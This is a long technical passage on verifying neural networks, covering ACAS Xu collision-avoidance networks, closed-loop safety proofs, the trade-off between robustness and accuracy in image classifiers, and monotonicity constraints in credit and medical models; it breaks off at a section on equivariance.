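A network that satisfied all ten properties could still cause a collision, for three reasons. Its advice may differ from the table's for inputs that no property covers. The table's advice may not keep the aircraft apart. Advisories that seem sensible one at a time may lead to a collision when an aircraft follows them in sequence.

The first gap, between the networks and the table, is the easiest to measure. An early version with one large network chose a different advisory than the table did at 2.02% of the grid points. Such averages can hide poor performance where a turn is needed, because "clear of conflict" covers much of the table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables point by point. The networks matched the tables at 92%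 to 98.5% of the points marked "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of those that call for a turn. Some of this mismatch probably comes from changes to the tables. The tables in this comparison have about 90 million points for each previous advisory, so they are not the table the networks learned from.

Boniol and colleagues also compressed the tables into five binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions that merge repeated parts. The diagrams take up about 12 megabytes and give the tables' exact advisory at every grid point, but they omit the scores, which the system needs to avoid several intruders at once.

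The diagrams allowed tests of the properties on the tables themselves. Property 8 holds, which supports the decision to retrain the network. Properties 5 and 7 fail after some previous advisories, but Katz and colleagues tested both only where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the tables satisfy them in that case. These two failures therefore don't establish Boniol and colleagues' conclusion that several properties proved for the networks are false for the tables. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, so the diagrams can't be used to test them as originally written.

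A more thorough approach is to check the network against the whole table and correct its mistakes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that did this for one pair of speeds and aircraft at the same altitude. Its builders divided the remaining space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Wherever the proof failed, the system used the table's entry instead of the network's output.

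Christensen and colleagues worked with HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on the ACAS X family. They ran the networks at every grid point, about 2 million for the first system and 36 million for the second, and stored every error in a backup table. With the backup table, each system therefore matches its original table at every grid point. If it also rounds each input to the nearest grid point, as the original table does, the two can never disagree. Without rounding, the inputs between grid points remain unchecked.

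This is a stronger check than the manufactured solutions used for simulations, which test only selected cases. It is possible because the table has finitely many entries, all already computed.

### Does the table keep aircraft apart?

A network that agreed perfectly with the table would still not guarantee safe flight. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with noisy sensors. Following the table led to a near-collision in about 1.47 of every 10,000 encounters. The rate was 1.85 for the first set of small networks and 1.45 for the last.

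The final networks did about as well as the table despite disagreeing with it in places. In one simulated encounter, they issued an alert seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision. A disagreement may therefore be an improvement, and a rule that counts every disagreement as an error would rule out that improvement.

No system can prevent every near-collision, since a faster intruder could chase the aircraft. Any proof of safety therefore needs assumptions about how both aircraft move.

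### Following the advice for a whole encounter

Closed-loop verification combines the network with equations of motion, because each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible situations into small cells and used a verifier to list every advisory the network could give in each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

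A proof for HorizontalCAS, with speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, showed that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart horizontally once they lose vertical separation. The proof failed when turn rates could vary slightly more, or when position errors could reach 5% of the distance. The failure doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because the method also includes some movements that cannot happen.

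VerticalCAS had a problem that cannot be found by checking its decisions one at a time. Suppose a pilot responds three seconds late. The system advises a descent because the intruder is just above, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. Once the aircraft has passed above the intruder, the system may advise a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. Repeated reversals like this made near-collisions reachable, and a rule against multiple reversals eliminated the near-collisions.

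Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original 45 networks over the full range of speeds. Their assumptions favoured the system. Sensors are perfect, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the protected aircraft follows each advisory at once. Their method works backwards from near-collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small pieces according to position, heading, speeds and the latest advisory.
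2. For each piece, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states for which a network gives the advisory that leads to the piece.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the near-collision is unreachable. If one lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in a near-collision.

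Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so the method can run the networks without analysing their ReLU units. The unsafe paths it finds are those of the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed each one without rounding. They usually found a genuine near-collision in less than a minute.

In one of these encounters, the aircraft start 61,462 feet apart at the same altitude. The protected aircraft flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet per second. If neither turned, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. After seven seconds the system advises a weak right turn, and from then on it advises only right turns, which take the aircraft back into the intruder's path. After 61 seconds they are 254 feet apart.

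None of the ten properties applies at any point in this encounter, so a network could satisfy them all and still cause this near-collision. The speeds, roughly 80 and 750 miles per hour, are extreme but within the system's stated operating range. Bak and Tran replayed the encounter only with the networks, so it doesn't show that compression caused the near-collision. The table might have advised the same turns.

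The networks look more clearly at fault in another encounter. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. A simple invariance property would require equal scores for both, but the list of ten does not include it.

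Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system with an added rounding step is safe when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. It checks the distance between the aircraft once a second. To rely on the proof, an operator would have to install the rounding step. In the original system, which has no rounding step, they found a near-collision at 964 feet per second, just below the proven range.

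Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches of 1.5 million encounters contained none.

More recent tools are fast, but the standard test covers only a few situations. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for closed-loop verification that includes VerticalCAS. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the protected aircraft, which is descending at one of four rates. The altitudes must stay more than 100 feet apart for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tool CORA proves the property for descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and refutes it for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot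 always makes the worst choice, the property holds only for 19.5. Each answer took less than a quarter of a second. Even when the property is violated, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the test ends, so the violations are not near-collisions.

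## Can a robustness requirement be wrong?

When 35 of the collision-avoidance networks failed property 2, Katz and colleagues blamed the property rather than the networks. A local robustness requirement can also be wrong, because the correct label may change somewhere inside the region where the requirement demands a single label.

### Two opposite errors

A network can wrongly change its answer from "3" to "8" because of faint noise, or keep the same answer when a change to the input should alter it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, but that an overly robust network still classifies as a 3.

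Write c(x) for the correct label of x, and suppose the network f labels x correctly. A nearby input x′ then reveals

a sensitivity error if f(x′) ≠ f(x) but c(x′) = c(x)

an invariance error if f(x′) = f(x) but c(x′) ≠ c(x)

A verifier that checks local robustness cannot find invariance errors, because an unchanging label is exactly what it tries to prove.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives some simple cases. A constant classifier makes only invariance errors. A less extreme classifier rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying a digit. This makes it very robust, since most small changes disappear in the rounding. But an image that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 can become identical after rounding.

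The same flaw can cause a sensitivity error or an invariance error, depending on which sphere the attacker starts from. In one artificial task, a classifier must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, and it still scores nearly 100% on test data. An attacker can cause a sensitivity error by sliding a point around the outer sphere, moving its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier calls it an inner point. The attacker can cause an invariance error by starting from an inner point and adding length only in the ignored coordinates, until the point lies on the outer sphere. The classifier still calls it an inner point.

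### A case where robustness costs accuracy

Networks trained for robustness usually label ordinary images less accurately. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a data distribution in which no training method can avoid this. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

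x₂, …, x_{d+1}, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of the 10,000 weak inputs is almost uncorrelated with the label. But their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who may change every input by 2η = 0.06 can move that average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so a classifier that relies on the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, as long as the attacker's change to x₁ is smaller than 1.

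No classifier can have both advantages. Consider inputs where x₁ is +1 but the weak inputs point to −1. They arise naturally when the label is −1 and x₁ happens to be wrong, which is 5% of the −1 cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford to get at most a fifth of these wrong. But an attacker can produce inputs that look just the same from +1 cases, by shifting the weak inputs whenever x₁ is right, which is 95% of the time. The classifier will answer +1 to at most a fifth of them, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, if x₁ is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most

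δp / (1 − p)

At 96% ordinary accuracy the limit is 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the distribution.

In this example, robustness requires the classifier to answer +1 on inputs that almost always have the label −1 when they occur naturally. A classifier therefore does not have to be robust at this radius to be accurate.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

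Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are not like this. They measured the distance between images with different labels, again as the largest difference in any single value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
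| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

For the last two collections, they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. An image that moves by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, over three times the usual radius. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in image classification. The classes do overlap in the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues built, because normal distributions are unbounded.

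Like the theorem about certified networks, this one shows only that a suitable function exists. The classifier needs the distance from its input to every possible image of a dog, not just to those in a collection. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that with a finite collection, an image may be closer to an image from another class than to any from its own, even if the classes are well separated.

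Other kinds of data may not be separated at all. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports that eight of 13 data sets were fully separated, but two others became so only after 21% and 32% of their examples were removed. The lender could easily have two past borrowers with identical records, one who repaid and one who defaulted.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to training methods, and they have some evidence. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, produced a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on 93% of its training images but only 44% of test images. On images of house numbers, adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised another method's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

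### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The gap has since narrowed but not closed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each collection. Robust accuracy here is the share of test images the model still labels correctly after a standard set of attacks, so a stronger attack could lower it.

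| Images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Some of the gap arises because the best ordinary models have different designs. The robust models scored an average of 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

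Larger radii reduce ordinary accuracy more. With one training method tested in *SORA* (2026), ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.4% at a radius of 4/255 to 61.2% at 16/255. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that raises both ordinary and robust accuracy over its baselines, which supports Yang and colleagues. But *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) supports the mechanism that Tsipras and colleagues described, because networks that learned only from features that small changes can alter still did well above chance on medical images.

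The networks may not be at fault for all of the remaining shortfall. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 models of many sizes and extrapolated from the results to predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation goes into training. They also showed attacked images to people in a small study and estimated that people would score about 90% too. In roughly 10% of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. To score 100%, a network would therefore have to give answers that people consider wrong.

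### Changes that people notice and networks ignore

Ordinary networks are also insensitive to some changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that has as many outputs as inputs and can run backwards. They combined the 1,000 outputs that serve as class scores from one photograph with the remaining outputs from another, then ran the network in reverse. The new picture looked like the second photograph but received exactly the scores of the first. A similar attack worked approximately on a conventional network, ResNet-152.

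They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error during training, which encourages a network to predict the right label but not to use every feature that matters. Their alternative also penalises the network if the label can be predicted from its unused outputs.

These pictures could differ from the originals by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether invariance errors also occur within the distances that robustness certificates cover. For each of 100 handwritten digits, a program searched the training images of other digits for a similar one, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then altered the original to resemble that image, without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of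 the people agreed on a new one.

| Largest change per pixel | Altered by | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

One model in the experiment was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On images the program altered to that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but the requirement rests on the false assumption that the original label remains correct throughout the region.

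Robust training made these errors more common. On images that people labelled differently after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. There were few such images, but agreement also fell as the training radius grew.

The argument from separated classes can overestimate the safe radius because it uses only distances between images in the collection, and the nearest image that people would label differently may not be among them. The closest MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, which suggests that any radius up to about 0.37 is safe, but some labels changed at 0.3 in the experiment.

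### When robustness stops being a necessary condition

Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different correct label. Local robustness at x with radius ε is a necessary condition for correctness only if ε is smaller than ε*(x). If ε is larger, every correct function violates the requirement, so a proof that a network satisfies it also proves that the network mislabels at least one input within ε of x.

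For the lender, ε*(x) can be tiny. An applicant whose correct score is 0.499 is "low risk", but another 100 dollars of debt might rightly change that label. Requiring the same label for everyone within 100 dollars of this applicant would then be a mistake. A Lipschitz bound on the score avoids this problem if it lets the score change as fast as the correct score does.

No single radius works well for images. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which moved the image a straight-line distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A radius large enough to include the noisy goldfinch also includes the pineapple, so it requires the network to give both the same label. A smaller radius allows the network to misclassify the noisy goldfinch.

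### Proposed repairs

A tester could choose a separate radius for each input, just below ε*(x). But calculating ε*(x) requires knowing the correct label of every nearby image, and the distance to the nearest example with a different label is only an upper bound. Even the exact value would not solve the goldfinch problem, because a ball extends equally far in all directions.

Another repair is to redefine adversarial changes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, and Bartoldson and colleagues likewise want attacks to produce only images that still fit their labels. Under this definition, the requirement cannot be false. But a verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs the requirement covers, and nobody can write one for a set such as all the images that still show a horse.

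A perceptual distance would measure how different two images look to people instead of how much their pixels differ. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone with an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest example. An imperfect perceptual distance could still be better than pixel differences, but if it were a learned network, a certificate based on it would be only as reliable as that network.

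Tramèr and colleagues also tried adding small rotations and shifts to robust training. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

The simplest repair is to keep the radius small, so that the requirement is true for nearly every input. Robustness of this kind seems to bring networks somewhat closer to human judgement. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people tended to agree with the robust model when robust and ordinary models labelled an image differently.

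In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas natural photographs of a class vary in only 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose, but it remained far above that of natural photographs even for the most robust networks.

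Reznik and colleagues tested four ImageNet models trained at a radius of 4/255. They generated 1,008 images, each classified differently by two of the models, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. The models agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one model in the pair, but none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to generate the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

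## What do experts' monotonicity constraints add?

A robustness requirement is easy to write, but choosing a safe radius requires knowing where the correct label changes. Experts are more likely to have the knowledge needed to write a monotonicity constraint. For example, a loan officer may be unable to state an applicant's correct risk but still be sure that missing another payment does not lower it.

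### From knowledge to constraints

The loan officer's rule has the same form as the lender's requirement that more debt never lowers the risk score. Doctors have similar rules. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. For seven of its 18 inputs, they used European risk tables and guidelines to set the direction in which the input could move the predicted risk. A more advanced tumour, for instance, could never lower the predicted risk.

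Experts can often compare inputs too. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* argues that, for the same number of late payments, a customer who pays later should get a worse score. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call this pairwise monotonicity. Let a be the number of more serious late payments, b the number of less serious ones, and z everything else about the applicant. The requirement is

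f(a + c, b, z) ≥ f(a, b + c, z) for every c > 0

The constraint is strong if it holds for all a and b, and weak if it holds only when a = b. Chen and Ye recommend the strong form for comparing payments 90 days late with payments 60 days late, and the weak form for comparing recent late payments with old ones.

The difference matters in practice. Chen and Ye trained a model on a public credit data set, enforcing monotonicity in each input and the weak pairwise form. The model adds up points for late payments, and more points mean a higher risk:

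| Number of late payments | 30–59 days late | 60–89 days late | 90 or more days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

An applicant with one late payment of each kind gets 3.9 points. If the applicant leaves the 30-day debt unpaid for another month, it moves to the middle column and the total falls to 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, so the model rewards paying later.

The fault arises because the first model scores each count separately and adds the scores. A second 60-day late payment adds only 0.3 points, less than the 0.8 for a first 30-day late payment. Chen and Ye therefore used a second model that scores the three counts jointly, and required it to satisfy the strong form of monotonicity. It gives 3.1 points before the delay and 3.2 after it, and is about as accurate as the first model.

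### Four ways to enforce monotonicity

The oldest method restricts the signs of a network's weights. If every weight is zero or positive and every activation function is increasing, raising an input cannot lower the output. Inputs that need no constraint can first pass through separate layers with unrestricted weights.

With ReLU units, this restriction limits the network to convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot represent a risk that rises quickly and then levels off. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) does level off, at x = 1, and it never decreases because the signs of its two negative weights cancel. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) generalise this idea in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. They prove that ReLU networks with four layers and no positive weights can approximate any monotone function, and they propose a layer that learns the suitable form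 during training.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, replace fixed unit functions with adjustable curves. Each coefficient of a curve equals the previous one plus e^ω, which is always positive, so the curve rises whatever value of ω training produces.

A lattice model is a table of scores on a grid, with interpolation between the grid points. The designer requires each entry to be at least as large as its neighbour on the lower-risk side. This condition is easy to enforce, but a table with only two values for each of 28 inputs would have 268 million entries. Deep lattice networks therefore combine many small tables.

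Tree ensembles add up the outputs of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. When a tree splits applicants by debt, the training program rejects any split that would give the high-debt branch a lower score, and it limits later splits so that they cannot undo the ordering. This makes each tree monotone in debt, so the ensemble is monotone too because it sums their outputs.

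The last method trains an ordinary network with a penalty for falling scores. A solver then searches for an input at which the score still falls. If the solver finds one, the developer increases the penalty and trains again. If it proves that none exists, the finished network has a certificate, but any further training invalidates it. Like other exact verifier queries, the search takes a lot of computation. Chen and Ye used penalties but checked a grid of points instead of running a solver, so their method gives no guarantee between the points.

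Sartor and colleagues compared the methods on five data sets. The table shows the share of correct predictions on two of them.

| Method | Guarantee | Loan default | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | Every network of this design | 65.2% | 89% |
| Sartor and colleagues' layers | Every network of this design | 65.4% | 94% |
| Deep lattice network | Every network of this design | 65.1% | 86% |
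| Constrained trees (XGBoost) | Every ensemble of this design | 63.7% | Not reported |
| Training, then certification | The certified network only | 65.2% | Not reported |

Krasnov and colleagues report 65.5% and 89.6% for their networks. The neural methods have such similar accuracy on loans that ease of training may matter more when choosing among them.

These guarantees concern the model's inputs, which may be summaries of the facts. Suppose a lender uses the average lateness of an applicant's late payments. If an applicant with two payments 60 days late makes another payment ten days late, the average falls from 60 to 43, so a model that is monotone in the average may give the applicant a better score for the extra late payment. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, notes that counts, trailing averages over a fixed period and maximums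 avoid this problem, because none of them falls when a single month's exposure rises.

### The cost in accuracy

The comparison by Sartor and colleagues includes no unconstrained model, so it doesn't show how much monotonicity reduces predictive performance. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured this reduction for tree ensembles on five credit data sets, using AUC, the probability that a model scores a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Koklev also reversed every constraint, so that, for example, more debt could never raise the predicted risk. The table shows the percentage of AUC that XGBoost lost.

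| Data | Cases | Constrained inputs | Loss with experts' directions | Loss with reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | About 3.7% |
| German loans | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

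The performance losses on the German data are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On the large data sets, the correct constraints barely reduced performance, partly because Koklev checked the directions against the training data and left ambiguous inputs unconstrained. On the Polish companies, the experts' directions reduced performance more than half as much as the reversed ones did, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by about 13%. Some of the experts' 41 directions may be wrong.

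A small loss is weak evidence that a constraint is true. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, gives a short proof:

1. A model that ignores an input never lowers its output when that input rises, so it satisfies the constraint. It satisfies the opposite constraint as well.
2. The best constrained model is therefore at least as good as the best model without the input.
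3. The constraint cannot cost more than the input is worth.

Even a false monotonicity constraint on an input lowers measured accuracy only slightly if other inputs carry the same information, because the constrained input then adds little. Kriuk shows this with a model that predicts wildfire severity. Constraints on four weather inputs lowered its accuracy score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.047 when each fire's location was also an input and by 0.347 when it was not.

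The loss of 21.2% under Koklev's reversed constraints shows that the constrained inputs carry information that the other inputs cannot replace, and that in the data this information relates to the output in the direction the experts expected.

Constraints can also improve accuracy on small data sets by preventing a model from fitting chance patterns. Chen and Ye studied 299 patients with heart failure. In their unconstrained additive model, high blood pressure and diabetes raised the predicted chance of survival. That model misclassified 18.9% of cases, compared with 17.6% for the constrained model. With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance.

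### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that this duty still applies when a complex algorithm prevents the lender from identifying the reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew this circular in May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), which removed an official interpretation but did not change the Act or the regulation. The separate Fair Credit Reporting Act requires notices from anyone who makes an unfavourable decision using a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, according to another circular printed in the *Federal Register* (2024).

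Monotonicity makes a stated reason more sensible. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that the reason for its decision was too many missed payments. If the risk score sometimes falls as missed payments rise, the applicant might have done worse with fewer. A score that never falls as missed payments rise rules this out, as long as everything else stays the same. But fewer missed payments might still have left the score unchanged. Monotonicity doesn't identify which input decided the case, so the lender still needs a reliable way to find the actual reasons.

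The duty to give reasons does not require a monotone model. Tan describes monotonicity as a standard way to meet bank supervisors' expectation that risk models be sound and explainable, but says that regulators do not require his strict version.

### When the data contradict the doctor

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project in the mid-1990s that tested ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another method that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

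The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression to use on patients.

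Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model shows each input's effect as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed protective. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

A constraint that asthma must never lower the predicted risk would have removed the dangerous rule, but the model would probably have learned to ignore asthma. Its prediction would still be too low for an asthmatic sent home, and the data can't show by how much, because so few asthmatics went without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but the expert would then have to supply the size of the increase.

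Abbas and colleagues found that constraints did suppress inputs in this way. Among their 435 bladder cancer patients, the cancer returned in 45% of those with the least advanced stage, but in 28% of those whose tumours had grown into deeper tissue. An unconstrained model learned this pattern. When the researchers made each patient's stage one step worse and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell in 74% of cases. With constraints, the predicted risk never fell, and AUC was 0.723 instead of 0.718, a difference that could be chance. But stage dropped to about 17th of the 18 inputs in importance, and the model made up the lost accuracy with unconstrained inputs.

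The constraint also corrects an error in the unconstrained model that the data did not support. Among these patients, those with more tumours had more recurrences, as doctors expect, but adding tumours lowered the model's predicted risk in 20% of cases.

It is less clear what the constraint on stage does. Abbas and colleagues think that patients with advanced tumours received stronger treatment, but the trial's treatment records didn't let them test this. They also cite evidence that, under one standard treatment, stage predicts whether the cancer progresses but not whether it returns. If so, the guideline's direction may be wrong for patients who receive that treatment. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model that ignores stage is still safer than one with an inverted effect, because another clinic may assign treatments differently. That seems right for choosing treatment, but the constraint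 may discard information that would help predict how patients will fare under the care they now receive.

### Who decides?

The right constraint depends on what the model is for. In slides titled *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana describes the original pneumonia model as correct for an insurer, which needs to know what happens to patients under normal care. The same model has to be repaired before doctors use it to choose treatment. Someone therefore has to decide how the model will be used before asking an expert whether its output should rise or fall with a given input.

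Even then, experts can mistake a real effect for noise. The pneumonia model's predicted risk falls slightly after age 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the data include very few patients that old, and in his slides Caruana enforces monotonicity to remove the dip. But they also mention in the 2015 paper that people who reach 100 may have unusual genes that help them survive, in which case the constraint would hide a real effect.

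Some constraints express a judgement about fairness, which data cannot refute. Chen and Ye require that a past felony raise a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending at least as much as a past misdemeanour. They argue that this is just because a felony is the more serious crime. People with several misdemeanours could still reoffend more often. Tan likewise treats monotonicity in credit as a commitment that a model must satisfy whatever its accuracy. An institution may reasonably make such a commitment, but it should then say that the score is no longer purely an estimate of probability.

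### How many functions remain?

Counting yes-or-no rules shows how much freedom monotonicity leaves. Suppose a lender records several warning signs, each present or absent, and a rule accepts or refuses each combination. Three signs have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A rule is monotone if adding a warning sign never turns a refusal into an acceptance. The last column counts the monotone rules that also satisfy pairwise monotonicity, with all the signs ranked from most to least serious.

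| Warning signs | All rules | Monotone | Monotone and ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 256 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 168 | 27 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 7,581 | 119 |

With five signs, monotonicity removes all but about two in every million rules, and the ranking removes most of those. The remaining rules can still differ greatly. For example, "refuse anyone with at least one sign" and "refuse only people with all five" both satisfy every constraint but disagree on 30 of the 32 combinations of signs.

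The number of remaining rules also grows very quickly as signs are added. With 20 signs, a lender could refuse everyone with more than ten, accept everyone with fewer than ten, and toss a coin to decide each of the 184,756 combinations of exactly ten. Every rule made this way is monotone, so there are at least 2¹⁸⁴⁷⁵⁶ monotone rules, a number with more than 55,000 digits. A lender who knew only that the correct rule was monotone could need at least 184,756 correct decisions to identify it.

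## What does building in a symmetry guarantee?

Developers can build invariance into a network's design, as they can with monotonicity, instead of checking for it after training. A single proof then shows that every network of that design is invariant at every stage of training.

### Equivariance

A risk score should stay the same when a clerk reorders the payment list, but some outputs should change along with the input. If a chemist rotates a molecule, its energy stays the same, while the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A function f is equivariant if

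f(gx) = g f(x) for every g in G

A group G is a set of transformations, such as all rotations, that can be combined and undone. A network is equivariant to G if transforming its input by any g in G transforms its output in the matching way. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change. A network is equivariant if each of its layers is, because each layer then passes a rotation of the input on to the next until it reaches the output.

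### Averaging and weight sharing

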